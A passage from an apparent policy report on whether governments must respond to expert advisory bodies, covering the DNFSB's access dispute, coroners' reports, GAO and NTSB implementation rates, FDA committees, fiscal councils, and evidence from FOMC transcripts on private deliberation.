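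The cross-party agreement that the studies describe has since broken down. Only a few MPs voted against the act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, arguing that it imposed costs on households and businesses. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had written the net-zero target into law in 2019, called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK also wants to abandon the target.

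The *Climate Change Act 2008* was still in force in August 2026, and the next general election need not take place until 2029. Repealing it would remove the targets, the committee and the duty to respond to the committee, unless a new law preserved some of them.

The *Climate Change Act 2008* already makes it difficult to weaken the 2050 target quietly. Ministers can change the percentage by order only if they see significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. A government that just dislikes the target needs a new act of Parliament, and Badenoch's pledge at least puts that choice to voters.

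### The US nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the plants that build and maintain American nuclear weapons. Accidents at civilian reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had led people to question whether the Department of Energy could oversee itself. The board covers about 100 facilities at ten sites. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that Congress wrote the statute to make the board's advice hard to dismiss.

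The main procedure has five steps:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation with its supporting data. The secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final recommendation, then publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must accept or reject it, in whole or in part, describe what the department will do and publish the answer.
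4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and send it to six congressional committees.
5. For whatever the secretary finally accepts, the department has 90 days to write an implementation plan, or 135 if it notifies Congress of the reasons, and a year to carry the plan out. If the work takes longer, the secretary must tell Congress why and when it will finish.

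This is a duty to comply or explain with a second round. A secretary can at first dismiss a recommendation with a vague paragraph, but then has to answer the board's reply while Congress watches. The procedure is slow, however. If the secretary rejects a recommendation and then accepts it, more than 18 months can pass between the first draft and the finished work, even if everyone meets the ordinary deadlines. When a threat is imminent or severe, the board therefore goes straight to the president, who decides.

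The law also lets the secretary accept a recommendation and then not carry it out because the department can't afford it or because it would interfere with the weapons stockpile. The secretary must report the reason to the president and Congress.

Four recent recommendations show how differently the procedure can end. Department of Energy (2026), in its annual report to Congress, gives the state of those it accepted:

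| Recommendation | Secretary's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-1, accident scenarios at the Pantex weapons plant | Accepted | The board closed it in January 2025 |
| 2019-2, safety of the Savannah River tritium facilities | Rejected | The board asked for yearly progress reports instead |
| 2020-1, nuclear safety requirements | Accepted | The department completed 11 of 17 milestones before October 2024, then delayed others |
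| 2023-1, transport of radioactive material within sites | Accepted | The department issued its plan in October 2024 and sent one of six deliverables in August 2025 |

The last of these began with Los Alamos National Laboratory not analysing accidents such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. The rejected recommendation also had some effect, because the department reported to the board on improvements at the tritium facilities. The department then missed the report due in April 2026, according to a letter the DNFSB (2026) sent that month to Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

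### The dispute over access

To make recommendations, the board has to know what is happening at the plants. In a 2018 order, the department claimed the power to decide what the board needed to see. Congress rejected this in December 2019. It replaced the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", and allowed the secretary to refuse access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the access for their work. It also confirmed that the board may see internal drafts but not publish them. The department issued a new order in 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

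The dispute has returned despite the clearer law. The board had no refusals to report for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it told Congress of eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). It had been unable to complete a review of electrical testers that help prevent stray current from reaching nuclear explosives.

Several of the denials followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 in which senior officials told site managers not to give the board draft standards, and to refer to headquarters any request they thought was outside the board's authority. The department argues that the board advises and does not regulate, that it may review only standards already in force, and that its staff sometimes ask about facilities or weapons outside its remit. The department is partly right, since the board has no authority over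 non-nuclear buildings and its functions exclude the safety of the weapons themselves.

But the memorandum left out the statute's next sentence, which entitles the board to any information on weapons that it needs for its work. The argument about drafts is even weaker, because Congress had rejected it in 2019. The board also has a sound practical reason for wanting drafts, since the best time to correct a safety rule is before it takes effect.

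In its April letter, the board asked Wright to resolve the matter within 30 days. By 10 July he hadn't replied. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

### A duty with no recommendations to trigger it

The secretary's duty to accept or reject begins when the board issues a recommendation, and the board can no longer issue one. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum. The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, as the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported. The acting chair's term ended in October 2025. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

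GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the agency could essentially offer only non-binding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. That year ended in January 2026. Lee was still the only member in late August, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), published by nuclear-news, a campaigning site that blames administrations of both parties for leaving seats empty.

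The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access rights also made it more vulnerable to vacancies, because it stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. A president can now shut down the recommendation procedure without removing anyone, by not nominating successors, and the Senate can do the same by not confirming nominees.

The board, which had a staff of about 110 in 2025, still publishes weekly reports from inspectors based at five of the sites. Lee argues in the April letter that the department must answer the board's information requests even when the board lacks a quorum, although some department officials have claimed otherwise. The public can therefore still learn about safety problems at the plants, but nobody can require the secretary to accept or reject a formal recommendation for fixing them.

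### The Dutch Framework Act

The Dutch Framework Act applies one response rule across many subjects, whereas the US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires responses only to presidential committees. Under article 24 of the Dutch act, a minister has three months to tell both houses of parliament the government's position on advice that it requested about policy or ministerial regulations. The same rule applies to advice on the main lines of policy that a body offers on its own initiative. According to Staatsblad (1996), the rule also covers committees that ministers set up for a single question, although the minister can dismiss their members and these committees cannot advise on their own initiative.

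A general rule protects new or obscure bodies that couldn't get a response clause of their own, but it also creates many deadlines. In December 2001 the Council for Public Administration, one of the advisory bodies, sent the government advice on its evaluation of the Framework Act itself. The interior minister's reply, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2002), cited the three-month limit but was dated 8 April, nearly three weeks late.

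A later minister conceded in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the government usually missed the deadline for responding and that the advisory bodies in particular found its responses poor. The minister thought stricter compliance wouldn't help much and that the bodies should fit their advice better to the political agenda. Better-timed advice may get a better response, but ministers largely set that agenda.

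The government then proposed abolishing the duty to respond. Opponents in the Tweede Kamer cited a warning from the Council of State, which reviews Dutch bills, that optional responses did not suit the advisory bodies' place in the country's checks and balances. One critic accepted that three months might be the wrong limit, but thought that was no reason to drop the obligation. In September 2014, *Amendement van het lid Schouw* (Schouw, 2014) proposed deleting the abolition from the bill. The duty appears to have survived.

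Abolishing the deadline would have been a loss even though ministers kept missing it. Under the act, a minister who is late must explain the delay to parliament, so members can ask for the response without first showing that the advice was good. However, the article does not require a reply to each recommendation, and the advisory bodies' complaint about quality suggests that a deadline alone encourages late, superficial answers.

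### What a court can enforce

Judges can most easily enforce the requirement that a response be given. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that courts can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but can't dictate how it uses its discretion. On that reasoning, if an energy secretary missed the 45-day limit, a judge could probably order the secretary to accept or reject a recommendation, but couldn't dictate which. Someone would have to sue, and the safety board is unlikely to because it belongs to the same executive branch. A British court would have less to enforce if ministers had already moved their deadline by order.

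Courts can sometimes examine the government's reasons too. The best evidence comes from two challenges to British climate plans under the Climate Change Act. Both relied on ministers' duties to prepare policies for meeting the carbon budgets and to report them to Parliament, rather than on the duty to answer the CCC.

In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful. The minister who approved it did not have enough information about how much each policy would cut emissions. The strategy also left out important details that Parliament needed, including that officials' figures accounted for only about 95% of the cuts required to meet the sixth carbon budget.

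The government published a replacement plan in March 2023. In May 2024 the High Court found that plan unlawful too, because the minister had assumed that its policies would deliver in full, which the evidence from officials didn't support. In both cases the court examined what the minister knew and whether the conclusion followed from it, not just whether a document existed.

Neither judge told the government which climate policies to adopt. A court reviewing a response to expert advice would probably show the same restraint, and rightly, because judges lack the committee's expertise and the minister's mandate. A law that requires the government to give reasons provides judges with something to examine, but it also encourages government lawyers to draft cautious answers that commit ministers to very little.

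Lawsuits are also a slow remedy. Campaigners won both cases, but four years passed between the government publishing the first unlawful strategy in October 2021 and replacing the second plan in October 2025.

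## Whether required responses change decisions

A host that answers its advisers on time and with reasons may still do what it had already planned. Bodies such as coroners, auditors, accident investigators, drug advisers and fiscal councils have had a right to a response, or something close to one, for long enough to produce statistics, and Meta's Oversight Board is a useful corporate comparison. Some of the numbers look impressive, but most are counts of replies or accepted recommendations, which are much easier to count than changed decisions.

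### Whether recipients reply

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds circumstances that could kill someone else must by law report them to whoever may have the power to act, and the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*). The reply must describe the action taken or explain why the recipient proposes none. This is close to comply or explain, but the coroner's duty is to raise a danger, not to recommend a remedy. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* notes that this duty is commonly misunderstood.

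Many recipients seem to miss the deadline. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* traced the replies to coroners' reports on deaths involving blood-thinning drugs:

| Recipients | Reports received | Replied on time | Replied late | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS bodies | 118 | 38% | 13% | 49% |
| Government | 17 | 18% | 12% | 71% |
| Professional bodies and regulators | 21 | 10% | 10% | 81% |
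| Others, such as care homes | 18 | 11% | 6% | 83% |

These numbers are small and cover only one type of death. They are also weak evidence about preventable deaths in general, because coroners report so few. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found that in a typical year about 1.2% of opioid deaths led to a report.

Counts of this kind can also miss replies that never reached the judiciary's website. InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial tracker, gives response rates of 60% for the Department of Health and Social Care and 62% for NHS England, but warns that replies sent privately to coroners may be missing. It lists 314 of the health department's replies as overdue. The Chief Coroner's lists of organisations that failed to reply, which cover deadlines from early 2024 onwards, name the department once. Many of the 314 replies must have been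 due before the period the lists cover, but others were probably sent and never published.

The official lists of non-responses are also the best available evidence on whether publicity prompts replies. The Chief Coroner published the first in December 2024, and until then the duty to reply had carried no penalty, according to InquestIQ's *Badge of Dishonour*. The lists in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) include only cases in which a coroner's office has confirmed that no reply arrived. The first list covers almost all of 2024 and has 25 cases. The next three cover about six months each and have 12, 9 and 3.

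The first list covers twice as long a period as the others, so the rate of cases hardly fell at first, and most of the improvement came a year later. The Ministry of Justice changed faster. It and its prison and probation service appear in ten of the first 25 cases and in none since. Being named seems to have embarrassed them into answering, but the lists don't give the number of reports each organisation received, so a drop in reports could explain part of the fall.

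It is unclear whether the letters prevent deaths. The Preventable Deaths Tracker complained in *Deaths in the NHS* (2024) that there was no national system for tracking and using the reports, which go to more than 2,000 organisations. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of reports about suicide and mental health, and described evidence on the rule's effectiveness as scarce. The Australian state of Victoria also requires organisations to respond to coroners, and researchers there surveyed 153 of them for *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*. Only 90 completed the survey, and they were reporting on their own conduct.

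### How many recommendations agencies carry out

When GAO, Congress's auditor, makes a recommendation to a US agency, the agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done about it. GAO then checks progress at least once a year. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, agencies had implemented 77% of its recommendations after five years, against a target of 80%.

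The previous year's figure was 70%, but GAO changed the measure between the two years. It used to allow agencies four years, and it added a fifth because they often kept working on recommendations after the fourth. The 70% and the 77% therefore appear to describe the same recommendations, made in fiscal year 2020 and counted a year apart. Past experience suggested that the extra year would add about four percentage points. It added seven, which is good news, but much less than a seven-point improvement on a constant measure would have been.

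An average can also hide slow progress on the recommendations that matter most. GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities and writes to the head of each agency about them. The figures for Veterans Affairs come from TechTarget's *GAO* (2026), those for NASA from ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) and those for Homeland Security from a separate ExecutiveGov article:

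| Agency | Overall implementation rate | Priority recommendations implemented in about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 2 of 29 |
| Homeland Security | 86% | 5 of 39 |
| NASA | 72% | 0 of 3 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The overall rate allows agencies five years, and the priority lists include only recommendations that agencies haven't yet implemented, so difficult ones accumulate there. Still, a reader who saw only Veterans Affairs' 88% rate would probably not guess that it had completed only two priorities in a year. One unfinished priority is a new patient records system, which the department began in 2018 and expects to finish installing by 2031.

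The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a similar right to an answer. The transportation secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Such steady rates suggest that each figure is cumulative over many years, so one bad year would barely change it.

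Journalists who broke the numbers down found much more variation. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 NTSB recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them because the response was unacceptable or because it had issued a new recommendation after another crash. The railway regulator did far worse, acting on five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

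The timing and cost of a recommendation seem to matter, as well as who receives it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB made 50 more recommendations in its final report in early 2026. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in an NTSB statement that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution, although she credited Congress with significant steps.

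An acceptance rate can also understate a body's influence. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are changes that companies and agencies made in connection with its investigations. After a Philadelphia-area train ran into the barrier at the end of its line, the operator worked with NTSB investigators and cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The NTSB had not yet finished its report, so there was no recommendation to accept.

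### Who decides what counts as implemented

GAO's work on duplicated federal programmes shows that a reported implementation rate can depend on whether partly addressed recommendations count. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) states that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" about 77% of its recommendations on the subject since 2011, and had fully addressed 72%. FedScoop's *GAO IDs up to $251 billion in cost savings across agencies* (2026) reported the 77% as the share that had "been implemented".

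GAO and the NTSB each judge for themselves whether a recipient has done enough, and both have a reason to look influential because Congress funds them. That doesn't make their figures false, since GAO requires documents as proof and the journalists took their unflattering numbers from the NTSB's own verdicts. But both agencies still have to decide whether a change on paper is enough. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked a county emergency agency to update its plans. The revised plan recommends that the agency pass any record of a train's make-up straight to the commander at the scene, but the agency has no legal power to make other responders comply. The NTSB classed its recommendation as fully implemented, which was fair because it had asked only for a better plan.

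Meta set up its Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations don't, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta still responds publicly to all the recommendations, and both Meta and the board track what happens to them.

The Oversight Board claims that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, according to the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board combines full and partial implementation and checks both against published information. Meta gives a higher figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where it commits to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations.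 That figure can include recommendations whose feasibility Meta explores for years. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, with no further updates planned on another two. These are mostly the recommendations still open, so they don't give an overall rate, but they show how much unfinished work a figure like 80% can include.

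The board has at least tried to measure results. In 2022 it decided a case about a slogan from the protests in Iran, and it later reported that Instagram posts containing the slogan had risen by 29%. This figure is more informative than an acceptance rate because it concerns what users could post. But people also use a protest slogan more when there are more protests, so the board can't attribute the whole increase to its decision.

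### When agreement is not influence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult questions about drugs, such as whether to approve a new drug. It can overrule them, but officials must record the reasons for the final decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) compared votes from 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 with the agency's later actions. The two usually matched. When they didn't, the agency was more likely to have approved a drug its advisers had voted against than to have refused one they supported.

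The smaller and more recent *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives figures for a rough test. The FDA's action agreed with the committee's recommendation in 75 of 88 meetings, or 85%. But in 61 of those 88 meetings, the committee had voted in favour of putting a drug on the market or keeping it there, without new safety labelling. An agency that ignored its advisers and always chose that option would have agreed with them 69% of the time. Only the remaining 16 percentage points of agreement therefore need explaining.

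Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the close match. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may accurately predict its decision, or the agency may arrange the committee to get the answer it wants. The study of temporary members bears on the third explanation. About half the people at these meetings were temporary members who joined for a single meeting, and choosing them would be an easy way to tilt a vote. The FDA's decision matched the temporary members' majority 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7% of the time. With only 88 meetings, a gap that size could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence either way. An agency can also influence a committee through the question it asks.

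The number of FDA committee meetings fell by more than half over the period Daval and colleagues studied. They suggest that the agency may have become more selective, or that cost played a part. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the agency's use of its advisers as strategic. An agency that can choose when to seek advice can agree with nearly all the advice it receives while seeking less of it.

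Advisers can also raise their success rate by recommending easier actions. In 2025 a pipeline regulator carried out an NTSB recommendation to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. Publishing a bulletin is far easier than redesigning the airspace around a busy airport, but both count equally toward the rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a host always accepts 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones. Without any advice, it would have made 80% of the easy changes and 5% of the hard ones anyway. Its advisers make 100 recommendations in each period, but over time they learn what the host likes to hear:

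| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Easy recommendations | 40 | 80 |
| Hard recommendations | 60 | 20 |
| Accepted | 36 + 18 = 54 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Changes the host would have made anyway | 32 + 3 = 35 | 64 + 1 = 65 |
| Changes caused by the advice | 19 | 13 |

The acceptance rate rises from 54% to 78%, even though the host is no more willing to listen and the advice causes about a third fewer changes. A legislature that rewarded the advisers for the higher rate would be encouraging them to become less useful.

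Nobody in this example has to be dishonest, since advisers who want to be practical will drop proposals that go nowhere, and sometimes they should. Conversely, a falling implementation rate might mean that a body has become bolder. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal year 2026, down from 1,833 the year before (GAO, 2026). That change alone will probably raise its 2031 implementation rate if it mainly dropped hard recommendations, or lower the rate if it mainly dropped trivial ones.

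### Comparing countries with and without fiscal councils

Fiscal councils, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, allow a better test. They make or check economic forecasts and monitor whether governments keep to their own limits on debt and deficits. Some governments are subject to a "comply or explain" rule, which requires them to follow their council's advice or explain why they haven't. Researchers can later compare the forecasts and limits with the actual figures, so they needn't rely on the council or the government to judge success.

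In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) compared countries with and without councils, using International Monetary Fund data up to 2016. Countries with a council tended to produce more accurate, and possibly less optimistic, forecasts and to comply more with their fiscal rules. The researchers call this evidence tentative, partly because many councils were new and they varied considerably.

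The main difficulty is that countries choose whether to have a council. A parliament that already worries about deficits is more likely to create a strong council, and also more likely to stay within its limits without one. A comparison between Sweden and a country without a council therefore partly reflects differences in their politics. And as with the Climate Change Committee, even if a council has a real effect, the duty to respond might not contribute to it.

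The IMF dataset, which covered 54 councils at the end of 2024, records legal arrangements but not how well they work in practice, so it can't show whether ministers answer a council carefully or ignore it. Practice can also differ from what the law would suggest. Austria's government, for example, regularly publishes responses to its council because it has committed itself to doing so, according to country notes from the Council of the EU.

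The IMF also has a stake in the answer. It published the 2018 study, and *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, notes that the IMF has increasingly recommended independent councils to its members. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work, although the study did not oversell its results, which it described as tentative.

Governments often break their own fiscal rules. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) reports that between 2014 and 2019, about 60% of advanced economies failed to comply with their debt rules and 20% breached their deficit limits. Having to explain a breach is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent one when cutting spending or raising taxes would be unpopular. The figures don't show that councils fail, because some of these countries had no council.

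### Deadlines, publicity and sanctions

A deadline alone seems to do little to ensure that replies arrive on time. NHS bodies replied on time to 38% of coroners' reports on blood thinners, and Dutch ministers usually miss the three-month limit for answering their advisory bodies. A deadline is still worth having, because without one nobody can list the late replies.

Publicity has a better record, at least for getting replies. The Chief Coroner's lists shrank from 12 cases to three within a year. But GAO has publicised its priority recommendations for a decade, and agencies still act on them slowly. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that the office overseeing American intelligence agencies had implemented one of 14 priority recommendations in about a year. GAO then removed the priority label from eight others and added a new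 recommendation, leaving six. This office and the three agencies in the earlier table implemented eight of 85 priority recommendations in total.

The difference is probably due to cost. An organisation on the Chief Coroner's list can stay off the next one by writing a letter, whereas Veterans Affairs would have to finish a national computer system to avoid criticism from GAO. Public tracking therefore probably works best when the recipient has neglected something cheap, and much less well when it has decided that the change isn't worth the money.

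Few of these duties carry sanctions, so there is little evidence on what sanctions achieve. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026), an article by a law firm, argues that the impact of coroners' reports is unclear without enforceable follow-through. A fine for failing to respond would probably produce more responses, but not better ones. The most suggestive evidence comes from public finance, where some fiscal rules specify in advance what a government must do once debt passes a threshold. The IMF reports that sound mechanisms of this kind can reduce the extra interest a government pays on its borrowing by 25%, which suggests that investors take such rules seriously. But these rules require a government to act, which goes well beyond a duty to respond, and the saving reflects what investors expect governments to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

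None of this research isolates the effect of a response duty on decisions. Doing so would require records that advisory bodies rarely keep. Before sending a recommendation, a body could record what the host already planned to do and how costly the change would be. Someone else could later judge whether the host had made the change. A government introducing a public list of late replies could apply it first to a random half of the recipients. If those organisations made more of the recommended changes than the others did, rather than just replying faster, that would be good evidence that publicity affects decisions.

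## Confidentiality: private deliberation and restricted information

Advisory bodies keep two kinds of secrets, and people often defend one with arguments that apply only to the other. A committee may hold its discussions in private so that members can speak freely, even if every document they discuss is public. It may also see restricted information, such as a company's source code, which it couldn't release even if all its meetings were public. Private discussion mainly protects the advisers, while restrictions on information protect whoever owns it, often the host or the company under examination.

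### Why expert committees meet in private

The Health Council of the Netherlands advises the Dutch government on the science of health, food and the environment. Collins (2010) reports in *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy* that Dutch officials invited three sociologists to observe the council at work. In *Democratisation of scientific advice*, Bal, Bijker and Hendriks (2004) traced ten of the council's reports using archives, about 80 interviews and nine focus groups.

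The council publishes its reports and the names of its committee members, but the committees meet in private. Since 1997 outsiders have been able to ask for information about how a committee worked. The council responded by writing public summaries of its minutes and keeping the full minutes confidential. A council secretary called confidentiality before publication "a way to resist lobbying" and said it made members more open with each other.

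Bal and colleagues give two other reasons for deliberating in private. Experts from different fields have to learn how to work together, which involves admitting ignorance and trying out ideas that turn out to be wrong. Bal and colleagues also argue that a scientific body needs to present a single position, and that the public would find its conclusion harder to accept after watching members disagree. They propose keeping the discussion private but publishing a report that explains the evidence and each step of the argument.

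The argument about lobbying is strong, because a company that knows which member is undecided can lobby that member directly. The argument that a committee should speak with one voice is weaker. It justifies hiding disagreements that the members later resolve, but not those that remain when they sign the report. The German Ethics Council, for instance, published its even split on immunity certificates. The study also has no open committee for comparison, and the Health Council paid for it.

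A committee that meets in private can't easily show that it gave one researcher's work no more weight than it deserved, except by explaining its reasoning in the report. A 2004 dispute, reported in *Dutch minister questions integrity of health advisers* (Sheldon, 2004), showed this difficulty. After the Dutch junior health minister, Clémence Ross, rejected the council's advice to offer all pregnant women screening for Down's syndrome, she raised concerns about the research behind it, particularly that of Howard Cuckle, whose declared interests had surprised her. She later said she had confidence in the advisers' integrity.

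A 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, to open the meetings at which a committee gathers evidence, but lets the committee deliberate in private. The Academies must then publish a short summary of each closed meeting, listing the members present and the topics they discussed. They must also name the proposed members early enough for the public to comment on them, and later name the report's outside reviewers. An agency may not use the advice if it managed or controlled the committee, which makes the private deliberation easier to accept.

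Practice varies elsewhere, as *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for UHC* shows in its description of a survey of eight committees that advise on which treatments a health system should fund. Brazil's committee met in public, those in Germany, the UK and Scotland met in private when necessary, and those in France, Thailand, Canada and Australia met in private. According to *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, Israel's equivalent became more open after a decade of media accusations about vested interests, and now publishes transcripts of its discussions and lets health journalists attend. Such committees can therefore function without privacy, though neither source measures whether openness made the advice better or worse.

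### When the Federal Reserve's members learned of the transcripts

The best evidence on how publicity affects discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Although the committee makes decisions, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) point out in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that it worked rather like an advisory body under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006. The other members offered opinions, and the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy he opposed.

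Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had typed up the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later extended the policy to new ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

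Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would never become public with what they said afterwards. Members did not make the change in response to how their discussions were going, so it is a useful natural experiment.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used it first. They looked at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal during the discussion. Formal votes would have been a poor measure, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice dissent on both interest rates and the likely direction of future policy once they expected publication.

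A simple comparison of before and after can mislead, since the economy also changed in the 1990s and there may have been less to argue about. Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing members with each other. A newcomer still has a reputation to make, so publicity should affect her more than a colleague whose ability everyone already knows. They estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \varphi\,(T_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

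Here $y_{it}$ measures something about what member $i$ said at meeting $t$, such as the number of questions asked. The term $\alpha_i$ captures the member's usual style, and $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected everyone at that meeting, including the state of the economy. $E_{it}$ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, $T_t$ is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is unexplained variation. The coefficient $\varphi$ shows whether experience mattered differently once members expected publication.

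They analysed two parts of each meeting separately: the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, and the discussion of policy, in which members have to react to the chair's proposal. The table gives the average change for all members, then the additional change for a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague, both as percentages of the average before November 1993.

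| | Economy: all members | Economy: newcomers' extra change | Policy: all members | Policy: newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, which suggests they prepared more. In the discussion of policy, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics. They were also more likely to go along with Greenspan, judging by a computer model that predicted dissent from the topics a member raised.

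That finding about dissent is the least secure. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The average changes should also be read with some caution, because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993. If the editing removed short interruptions, the meetings would look less lively than they were.

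To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what other members discussed later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence over other members, including Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. They do not conclude that monetary policy improved. Other members might also have taken up newcomers' topics because newcomers had become better at choosing safe ones.

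Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate the effect on the quality of members' recommendations. They used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after 1993. Governors, who work in Washington, disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change, and that rate fell by about ten percentage points. The decline was much smaller among the presidents of the regional banks.

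Yet in their model, publicity made a correct recommendation more likely overall. It did better than secrecy in recessions and worse in booms. The main reason is that members known to favour higher or lower interest rates restrained that leaning to look competent and unbiased. On this account, some of the lost dissent reflected only bias. But the correct recommendation is itself estimated, partly from the pattern of members' recommendations. If publicity led them all into the same mistake, that mistake could be counted as correct.

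### What to keep private

These studies support publishing what members prepare in advance but keeping their open discussion private. The Bank of England uses a version of this approach. Members of its interest-rate committee debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. An advisory body could similarly publish its evidence, its reasoning and a signed statement from any member who disagrees, while keeping no verbatim record of the discussion.

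That extrapolates from a committee of central bankers, who can move markets with their words and are unusually conscious of their reputations. A part-time adviser who plans to return to her laboratory may care less about how she sounds in a transcript, though she may care more if she hopes for a job with a company the body assesses.

Private meetings also tend to reappear when the official ones are opened. American law discourages members of the interest-rate committee from meeting in advance as a group, but former governor Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they repeated their analysis without the governors, so such visits probably don't explain their results. But the visits show how a host who attends public meetings could still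 settle matters privately beforehand.

### The Huawei oversight board

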